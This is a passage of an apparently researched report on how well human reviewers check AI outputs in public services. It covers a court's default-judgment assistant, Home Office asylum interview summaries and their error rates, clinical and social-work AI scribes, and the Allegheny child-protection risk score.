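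An Australian experiment supports the same conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. People who saw three relevant passages took 33 seconds per fact, compared with 46 seconds for those who had the whole article, with no significant loss of accuracy. Those who saw an AI-written explanation instead took 25 seconds, but they accepted 87% of the facts when only 70% were right. The court could test a version of its tool that shows the quotations without the explanation.

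Quotations are useful only to reviewers who read them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations made people trust a chatbot's answers more, although participants checked fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. The Default Assistant reduces this problem by showing the quoted text next to the recommendation. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites evidence that people engage more with sources shown this way.

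Reading the source does not always protect a professional from an AI's errors either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with citations and rated whether the citations supported it. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when a doctor had been right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the LLM, and in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Even so, reviewers are probably least likely to catch a wrong answer when it appears next to a genuine quotation that seems relevant.

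### Evidence the tool did not find

Checking a quotation also won't show a reviewer what is on the pages the tool never retrieved. Suppose a declaration gives a date of last payment that makes the lawsuit timely, but an account statement elsewhere in the file shows an earlier date that makes it too late. If the tool retrieves only the declaration, it will recommend "satisfied" and quote a real sentence. A reviewer who checks only that sentence will approve a judgment that the court should refuse.

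The opposite error is also hard to check. A quotation can show that evidence exists but not that it is missing, a problem Fok and Weld call one-sided verifiability. When the tool recommends "not satisfied" because it found no evidence, the reviewer therefore has to search the file.

A wrong "satisfied" is the more serious error because it harms a defendant who is not there to object, while a wrong "not satisfied" only takes some of an attorney's time or delays a creditor who can correct the papers. The researchers saw few retrieval failures in the 20 cases they used to develop the tool, but that sample is too small to rule out a rare, serious problem. The court could measure the risk by having someone read the whole file in a random sample of approved cases.

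### Use in the court

Nobody has yet tested the tool in live court work. Court attorneys know these cases far better than the students did, but they have only four minutes a case, less than half the time the students had. Unaided reviewers would probably miss more defects at that speed, so the tool could help more, but reviewers using it would have less time to check its quotations. Even the aided students needed slightly more than four minutes a case, at 37 seconds for each of seven requirements.

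Attorneys might check the tool less after hundreds of cases than the students did in a four-hour session. Schwartz (2026) supports tools of this kind in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* but warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. The researchers tested for race and gender bias by replacing defendants' names with names that suggest a different race or gender. The tool's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, but they did not test other possible sources of bias, such as addresses.

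The court's rules may also change. Several judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and someone would have to build any new rule into the software and retest it.

The team plans a year-long study at the court. According to an earlier draft of its paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), this study will come before any permanent deployment. That draft reported an accuracy gain of 5.6%, but the team later revised its sample.

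## Summaries of asylum interviews at the British Home Office

The interview summaries that the British Home Office piloted for its asylum caseworkers had no links to the source pages, unlike the Default Assistant's recommendations. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more. The summaries are now used nationally, and a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

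### Two tools in one decision

A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to judge whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution in their home country. The evidence comes mainly from the claimant's interview and information about conditions in that country, and the Home Office has a tool for each.

Asylum Case Summarisation uses an LLM to condense the interview transcript into a short document. Caseworkers read this summary to learn about a case, or to resume work on one, before they decide it.

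Asylum Policy Search answers questions about a country by finding and summarising passages in the Home Office's policy notes. Caseworkers use it to prepare for interviews and write decisions, and the Home Office expects them to open the full note as well. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects that the tool summarises notes that are already summaries and are slow to be updated. Caseworkers who read the notes directly would face the same gaps, but the tool's summaries may leave out further details.

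Norris (2025), then the minister responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". This is true in that neither tool grants or refuses a claim, but both can affect the outcome by changing what the caseworker reads.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried each tool in two decision-making units and published the results in April 2025.

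| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when writing the decision. Caseworkers reported these times themselves. The Home Office chose the units because they were available and does not mention assigning caseworkers to groups at random, so differences between the caseworkers or their cases may explain some of the time saved.

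Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion met the standard with and without each tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample sizes. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases in the summaries pilot, they could have missed a large change. If about half of decisions normally meet the standard, which is close to what the borders inspector later found, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points in either direction.

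The survey results are even weaker evidence because the samples were small. Ministers and critics have both repeated that 23% of users were "not fully confident" in the summaries, which amounts to six caseworkers out of 26 respondents. The 5% who lacked confidence in policy search were two people out of 39.

To look for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers who had used the summaries, and none felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People may be poor judges of whether a summary has influenced them, just as the Los Angeles caseworkers were poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy.

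### A screened tool

In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before it could reach a caseworker. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This protected claimants during the trial, but it also means that the results exclude the tool's worst summaries. The Home Office did not keep this screening when it introduced the tool nationally.

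Specialists had approved every summary in the comparison, so the pilot could not show how a bad summary affects a caseworker's decision. It also provided little evidence about over-reliance, because caseworkers had few wrong summaries to follow or catch.

The figure for time saved also leaves out the specialists' work. Caseworkers without the tool took about 72 minutes to review a transcript. A specialist who compared a summary with the whole transcript might therefore spend more time than the summary saved, which would make it hard for the Home Office to screen summaries and still save time.

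### Error rates after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had access to policy search by July 2025. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, covered it briefly in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) and found that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In his office's survey of caseworkers in summer 2025, 137 people rated the AI tools they had used; 40% said the tools had made them more productive and 28% disagreed. These answers also cover tools other than policy search, which was still new. Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

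The Home Office began using the interview summaries on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris had answered a parliamentary question about error rates with the pilot's figures, adding that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the evaluation methods. The pilot had included screening, but the Home Office was about to use the tool without it.

Specialists now check a small sample of summaries, a method called dip sampling. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, spent six months gathering information about the tools through parliamentary questions, ministerial letters and freedom of information requests. Its October 2026 paper, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot.

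*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a freedom of information disclosure about quality assurance after the rollout. According to the disclosure, specialists checked 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45. These figures do not account for the other 19.

A summary goes to a second review if it fails the first or someone flags it. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30. Only 45 summaries had failed the first review, so at least 11 of the 56 had not. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an article from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), an information service on immigration law, reports that Open Rights Group compares the results of both reviews with the pilot. The intervals below are calculated from the disclosed counts and show the range of true failure rates that fit the sample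 reasonably well.

| | Failed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live use, first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Live use, second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Pilot screening | Not published | 9% | – |

The first-review rate is clearly above 9%. The increase is less certain if the second review is treated as correct, because the lower end of the second-review interval is close to 9% and the pilot's figure also has a margin of error. The intervals also assume that specialists picked the summaries at random. If they concentrated on difficult cases, the rate for all summaries would be lower.

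The standards differ as well. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. In live use, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. One of the marking form's three other criteria covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on it does not itself cause a failure. A specialist could still call a summary with a glaring gap "not useful", so Illingworth's conclusion that an omission cannot fail a summary is slightly too strong. Summaries with less obvious omissions could be among the 139 passes, and in that respect the 22% may be an underestimate. However, "not useful" might cover faults, such as poor organisation, that the pilot's specialists would have let through.

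The 0.3% figure is a rough estimate because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Open Rights Group divided the 203 checks by an estimated 70,000 cases over four months, but the tool was live for only about three of those months, and some cases may not have involved a summary. The true share could be several times higher and still be small. The Home Office aims to check 2% of asylum decisions routinely, and 203 checks would reach that level only if the tool had produced about 10,000 summaries.

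A sample of 203 summaries is large enough to show that errors are common, but checking it does little to protect claimants. If 22% of all summaries are unfit, specialists see only a few of the unfit ones, and caseworkers have to catch the rest. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool produced only a few thousand summaries in that time, so few reports would mean that caseworkers seldom notice the errors or seldom report them.

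There is no error rate for the policy search tool. The pilot asked users how confident they were in its answers but published no measurement of whether the answers were right. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing the tool. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that this testing had ended.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Suppose a claimant says that the police arrested him in 2021 and again in 2023, and that he gave the wrong year at an earlier interview because he had confused the two arrests. A summary might mention one arrest and the conflicting dates but leave out his explanation. Every sentence in the summary would be true, but a caseworker could reasonably conclude from it that his story was inconsistent.

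Every summary leaves out most of the interview transcript, so readers expect gaps and cannot tell from the summary alone whether an omission is harmful. Good writing makes harmful omissions harder to notice, because an account that flows smoothly from one event to the next seems complete. AI-written notes of medical consultations have the same weakness.

The LLM also selects facts before the caseworker has compared the claimant's story with the country evidence. A village's name may look like background detail until a policy note shows that an armed group has been attacking people there. By then, the caseworker may be working from a summary that omits the village.

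Page references would help caseworkers check what a summary includes, though not what it leaves out. The designers omitted them from the pilot version to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result, presumably because they still had to search the transcript for details.

### Whether caseworkers read the transcript

The Home Office's main reply to its critics is that caseworkers read the transcript anyway. Norris told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. If caseworkers do read the transcript, an omission from the summary would do little harm, because they would find the missing fact there.

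This is hard to reconcile fully with the time saving, since the 23 minutes came from reviewing transcripts faster. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. But caseworkers may also read a long transcript faster when they already know the outline, and return to it less often when writing the decision. The pilot did not separate faster reading from skipped reading. The Home Office could get some evidence by recording how long caseworkers have each transcript open.

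Caseworkers have strong reasons to skip steps. In Tuckett's survey, 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and 84% thought senior managers put quantity first. Turnover was about 42% a year, and those who left had typically done the job for 11 months. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, against a target of 75%, although the Home Office's own analysis put the figure at 62%. In about 6% of the sampled decisions, checkers judged the outcome to be probably wrong or found a serious error, such as one involving safeguarding.

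These problems predate the national use of summaries, so the tool did not cause them, and they could even be a reason to use it. A hurried caseworker with a decent summary might miss fewer important facts than one who skims 50 pages, much as a mediocre chatbot helped benefits caseworkers on questions they usually got wrong. The Home Office would have to compare decisions made with unscreened summaries to decisions made without any to find out, and it has published no such comparison.

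Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to its analysis, reported by EIN, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, because the backlog had shrunk and staffing and priorities affect both figures. But the minutes saved in the pilot have not led to faster decisions overall.

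### Claimants and the legal opinion

Claimants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their case. A claimant might notice from a refusal letter that the caseworker had overlooked something, but could not know that a summary was the cause. The Home Office may not find out either. Tuckett reported that, after a change of computer system, the department could not send appeal results back to the units that had made the decisions.

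Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion on both tools by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Its firmest conclusion is that the Home Office's failure to tell claimants it is using AI is "likely to be unlawful". EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes the reasoning that a decision based on inaccurate information could have grave consequences, and that claimants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words. The barristers conclude that fairness therefore entitles claimants to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to see the summary. They add that inaccurate summaries of personal data would breach data protection law, as would denying claimants the chance to correct them.

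Several of the other conclusions depend on how caseworkers use the summaries. If a caseworker relies on a summary instead of the transcript, the decision may ignore relevant evidence or rest on a serious factual mistake, and either could make it unlawful. Human rights law requires a rigorous examination of the claim when a claimant fears torture, and the barristers think a risky tool without proper safeguards is unlikely to provide one. They also argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions and whether alternatives exist. A caseworker who reads the full transcript avoids much of the risk of missed evidence and factual mistakes, but the Home Office still has this duty.

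The opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling, and the organisation that commissioned it campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. The barristers wrote it in March 2026, before the summaries went live, and knew only the pilot's 9% failure rate. The later failure rates strengthen their argument that the Home Office needs to investigate further.

### Oversight and the possible inspection

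The Home Office has replied to some of the complaints about secrecy. Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. The department says that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. It also says that it has carried out equality assessments, but the barristers could not find published copies. In April 2026, another Home Office minister said that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish its data protection assessments (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*). It has since released redacted versions, according to Open Rights Group, but still withholds the instructions that the summary tool gives to the LLM.

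The Home Office plans no independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". This is a weak reason, since an early audit could find faults before they affect more claimants. The department's own evaluation recommended fixing the limitations found in the pilots before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and fully evaluating the tools after deployment. The dip sampling partly meets the recommendation on monitoring, but ending the tests of policy search conflicts with it.

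The borders inspector could examine the tools without waiting for the Home Office to ask. His legal powers cover how caseworkers reach decisions and the country information the department gives them. The barristers urged an inspection in March 2026. Tuckett's report on asylum casework, published in June, has only one paragraph on AI. His inspectors gathered their evidence in 2025, before the summaries were in general use. In October 2026 Open Rights Group reported that nobody had independently inspected the tools, and called on the Home Office to request an inspection and suspend both tools.

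## AI note-taking in clinics and social work

A doctor who reviews an AI-written note can check it against their own memory of the conversation, whereas an asylum caseworker may know an interview only from its transcript. The doctor's check has to be quick, though, because clinics adopt these tools mainly to reduce the time staff spend on paperwork.

AI note-taking tools are called ambient scribes in medicine and AI transcription tools in British social work. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 88 medical products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85 local authorities use transcription tools in social care, and 98% of general practitioners have access to one through a single digital platform.

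### From conversation to signed note

A phone or computer captures the conversation, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. The software gets some words wrong and misses others. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found a note that had cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, instead of Cetraben, a moisturiser for skin conditions. The names sound alike, so this was probably a speech recognition error.

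The software also has to work out who is speaking. Note Buddy, a scribe built by Singapore General Hospital and described in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, labels the speaker and the language of each word. If a scribe attributes a daughter's remark about her own chest pain to her father, his note may list a symptom he never had.

An LLM then condenses the transcript into a note, usually under standard headings such as the patient's account, the examination, the assessment and the plan. It has to choose what to keep and how to rephrase it, which creates further chances for error. These examples come from the audit by Fox and colleagues:

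| Type of error | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Doctor and patient spoke by telephone | Findings from a physical examination |
| Omission | The doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | The doctor's advice, but no diagnosis |
| Plan recorded as fact | The patient still had to book a heart tracing (ECG) | ECG performed that day |
| Retracted statement | The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead | Thumb splint applied |
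| Wrong person | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg, four times a day |

Finally, the clinician reads the draft, edits it and approves it for the patient's record.

### Time saved and burnout

Two randomised trials published in late 2025 tested scribes in ordinary American clinics. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut their time writing notes by 9.5% compared with those without a scribe. The 1.7% reduction with DAX was not statistically significant. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved in those visits may be larger. On a work exhaustion scale from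 0 to 4, scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result was also compatible with no change.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They were randomly assigned to receive an AI scribe made by Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day. Participants also did half an hour less work outside working hours, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of daily figures.

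The burnout results come from surveys of people who knew whether they had the scribe, and the Wisconsin participants had all been willing to try one. Still, the results of both trials agree in direction. The time savings are smaller and less consistent than the effects on burnout. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes an observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, in which the 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the evidence of time savings as low-certainty.

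Rebecca Mishuris, the five-centre study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest time savings probably don't fully explain the fall in burnout. Wisconsin clinicians said in interviews that they paid more attention to patients and felt less mental strain, which may be another reason. If that is the main benefit, clinics could ask clinicians to check the notes more carefully without losing most of what clinicians value about the tool.

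### Errors in the notes

The trials give only a rough idea of accuracy. Physicians in Los Angeles reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". In Wisconsin, an LLM rated the accuracy of 7,966 notes at an average of 4.44 out of 5, but a set of notes with a high average can still include a small number of dangerous ones.

Draper and colleagues played recordings of eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes in 2024 and early 2025, then compared the notes with a transcript to find individual errors. Every product made errors. Omissions accounted for 84% of them, with a median of one to six omissions per consultation, depending on the product. Four doctors rated how serious each error could be. They considered 19% of inventions and 18% of factual inaccuracies serious, but only 5% of omissions. Omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors.

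Fox and colleagues tested newer versions, mostly from August 2026. They ran 142 consultations, many of them acted, through three scribes and used LLMs to search the 565 resulting notes for errors. Two LLMs from different developers then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one of these survived in 31% of notes. The figure falls to 25% without invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. Both also thought every rejected candidate they saw was a real error, so the count probably misses some.

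In a sample of the notes, the share found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on which LLMs reviewed them and how strict their instructions were. A hospital therefore cannot compare two suppliers' error rates unless the errors were counted in the same way. For the same reason, the lower share of omissions in this audit, 23%, does not show that newer scribes leave out less.

A low error rate per sentence can also mean that many notes contain errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If the errors occur independently, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invention and a 12% chance of containing one that could affect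 diagnosis or treatment.

There is less evidence from real visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, close to the 15% in their own audit. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), some physicians described wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses, while others said the scribe prevented the typos they make when typing and listening at once.

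AI notes should be compared with the notes clinicians write themselves, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's study that found invented information in 31% of AI drafts and 20% of physicians' own notes. In another study they cite, thirty raters who did not know who had written each note scored eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every aspect of quality. Both studies assessed drafts, so the effect on patients depends on what clinicians correct.

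### What clinicians change before signing

Clinicians make substantial corrections to AI drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 AI drafts with the notes that doctors at a Melbourne hospital filed. The doctors added 18,140 words to drafts totalling about 44,600. The paper's published counts imply that 83% of the additions contained information already in the transcript, so the doctors were mostly restoring what the scribe had left out.

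The doctors deleted much less, 2,274 words, and at least half the notes had no deletions. The drafts may have contained few false statements, or the doctors may have overlooked them. The researchers did not count the errors that remained after editing.

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with a similar gap, analysed editing records from Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider. Of 376,596 drafts, 37% had no recorded edit. Clinicians may have accepted these unchanged, edited them later in the record system or discarded them. For most of the others, the median time from first to last edit was 93 seconds, which includes pauses but not any reading before the first change. Neither editing time nor the share of unedited drafts changed much with experience, so there is no clear sign that clinicians grew complacent.

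Clinicians spent 55% less time editing notes of telephone consultations than notes of in-person visits. Shorter conversations may explain the difference, but Fox and colleagues also found invented physical examinations in telephone notes. A clinic could easily have its software flag any examination finding in a telephone note.

### The cost of a proper check

In the Melbourne study, Akhlaghi and colleagues used typical typing and reading speeds to estimate how long the notes would take with and without the scribe. Their totals work out to about 4.2 minutes to type a note in full and 2.5 minutes with the scribe (10 seconds to generate the note, 45 to read it and 95 to edit it), a saving of 1.7 minutes per note.

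Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts, and 200 of them contain one harmful error each. That rate is an assumption, somewhat below the 25% of notes with any verified error in the stricter count by Fox and colleagues. The number of harmful errors that reach the record is:

errors left = drafts × share with a harmful error × (1 − share caught)

A ten-minute consultation might produce a transcript of 1,500 words, which takes about 6.3 minutes to read at the speed used in the Melbourne estimate. The table compares four ways of checking. The share of errors that each one catches is also an assumption, since none of these studies measured it.

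| Check | Time saved per note | Share caught | Harmful errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign without reading | 4.0 minutes | 0% | 200 |
| Read and edit the draft | 1.7 minutes | 50% | 100 |
| Read and edit, then spend 30 seconds on medicines, allergies, examination and diagnosis | 1.2 minutes | 75% | 50 |
| Read and edit, then read the whole transcript | −4.6 minutes | 95% | 10 |

Reading every transcript would take almost four times as long as the scribe saves, so a clinic that adopts a scribe to save time is unlikely to require it. Even the 30-second check may take too long in practice. At 20 patients a day, the 16 minutes saved in the five-centre study comes to 48 seconds per patient, and the check would use more than half of that.

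Whether 100 remaining errors are acceptable depends on how many the clinicians would have made themselves. If their own notes would have contained 100 harmful errors, they must catch half of the scribe's 200 to match that. If 31% of the scribe's drafts and 20% of clinicians' own notes contain inventions, as the supplier's figures suggest, clinicians would have to remove the inventions from slightly more than a third of the affected drafts to match their own rate.

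As with the asylum summaries, omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that a clinician who does notice one must reconstruct the missing detail from memory. Software can help more with false statements. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements in hospital summaries, but the title of their companion paper refers to the "omission blindness" of such checkers. It would be sensible to have software look for unsupported statements and the clinician look for gaps soon after the visit.

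### Transcription tools in British councils

Social work has much less evidence of this kind. The main British study is by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law.

Many of the social workers liked the tools. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* lists less time on administration, better relationships with the people they support and a better work-life balance among the benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes a claim by Keir Starmer, the British prime minister at the time of the research, that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork", and adds that evidence of real-world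 effects is badly needed. Interviews cannot measure how much time the tools save.

The councils' own evaluations do little to fill the gap. The institute calls current approaches "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that these approaches prioritise efficiency over outcomes for people. A council that measures only time saved would rate a tool highly even if social workers saved that time by not checking its output.

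Serious errors have already reached official records. CARE reports that some records contain false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The interviews don't measure how often this happens, and medical error rates may not apply to social work. Draper and colleagues found a median of five errors in notes of a rash consultation with an uncertain diagnosis, and zero in notes of a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and plan. Social workers' conversations often involve uncertainty and conflicting accounts. Draper and colleagues also advise clinicians to look for missing psychosocial details, which are often the main content of social work records.

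Social workers disagree about what reviewing a note involves. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding that they assume full responsibility for the tools but vary significantly in their views of reliability and of the "human in the loop". For example, one social worker might compare a draft with handwritten notes while another reads it through for tone, and the council's system would show that both had approved it.

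### After an error enters the record

People who were not present rely on a signed note as evidence of what happened. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. An emergency doctor who trusted that entry might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. If a note wrongly records that an ECG was done, staff might not arrange one.

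In social care, if an AI tool falsely records that a mother has suicidal thoughts, the error could influence an assessment of whether her children are safe with her. If the tool omits her account of a partner's violence, the next social worker may not know to ask about it. Later reports may repeat either error, and each repetition can look like independent confirmation.

The person a note describes may find it hard to prove that the note is wrong. The scribe at Capio does not store audio, which protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what they said. Showing patients and families the note soon after the meeting would let them correct it while everyone still remembers the conversation.

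### Rules on reviewing the notes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells healthcare organisations to train staff, keep auditing the notes, and make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that professionals must check and correct the output before adding it to a record, and remain fully responsible for its accuracy. The guidance recommends extra checks in more complex situations, such as translated conversations. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises professionals to confirm that their organisation has approved the product.

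A clinician who skims a note and clicks "approve" may appear to comply with these rules, so some organisations add controls to the software. At Capio, clinicians cannot transfer a draft to the medical record until a mandatory review period has passed. Managers can monitor how often staff edit and transfer notes, and monthly audits check for invented or missing information. Clinicians could still wait out the review period without reading the draft, but managers could use the monitoring to identify anyone who never makes changes.

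Hospitals also need to audit scribes regularly after approving them. Afshar and Baumann warn that a supplier can update its scribe without notice, so the tool tested in week 2 may behave differently in week 15. Their health system checks usage and documentation data over rolling two-week periods and investigates sudden shifts.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute published its findings in February 2026, social workers were fully accountable for what AI note-taking tools produced, but many lacked training and guidance. Social Work Today reports that the institute wants policymakers and regulators to help develop clear guidance on using AI in statutory processes, and expects councils to define the outcomes they want before they buy a tool.

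## Risk scores for child-protection workers and judges

Child-protection agencies also use software that can combine years of records about a family into a score estimating a child's risk. The score is for a worker who has only minutes to decide whether anyone should visit the family. Courts use similar scores for defendants.

### How the Allegheny score works

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a report of concern about a child (a referral) alleges abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator for the rest, mostly allegations of neglect, which make up about four in five referrals.

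To build the second version of their tool, described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) began with 82,211 records, each covering one child in one referral between 2010 and 2014. Each record had 451 facts about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator, from sources such as child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and birth records. They did not use race.

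The researchers then trained a model on part of the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years. They used LASSO regression, which gives each fact a weight and drops those that add little to the prediction, and the resulting model kept 126 facts.

For a new referral, the tool estimates each child's chance of removal and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of children, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5%. Staff see only the highest score in the family. This helps explain why 24% of referrals met the high-risk rule in 2019, although only 15% of children score above 17.

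| Referral (2019 rules) | What staff see | Default | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High-Risk Protocol" | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this with a written reason | 24% |
| Highest score below 11 and every child aged 12 or over | "Low-Risk Protocol" | Do not investigate, but staff may | 4% |
| All others | The score, on a coloured bar | None | 72% |

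The model is moderately accurate. In a randomly chosen pair of one child whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed, the removed child has the higher estimated risk about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 74% for Black children and 77% for others.

### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

The model behind Allegheny County's risk score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, although the county's Department of Human Services says on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Harm would be a better target, but no agency has a full record of it because much abuse never comes to light. The county does have a record of removals, which courts order only when they have serious concerns.

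Removal also depends on whether someone reports the family, the county investigates, and the investigator finds enough evidence to convince a court. Two children in equal danger can have different chances of removal if teachers, police and doctors watch one family more closely. A model trained on removals will reproduce that difference, and it will treat a child whose abuse nobody discovered as safe.

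The tool's first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped this target partly because a high score could simply mean the child was caught up in a custody dispute. Black children were also most over-represented at the referral stage.

The researchers compared scores with hospital records to test whether the remaining target reflects real danger. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for an injury. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). The researchers found no statistically significant link overall with cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, but they did find one among non-Black children (1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit). Some of the link with injuries may therefore reflect general health or hospital use.

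### When a fault produced wrong scores

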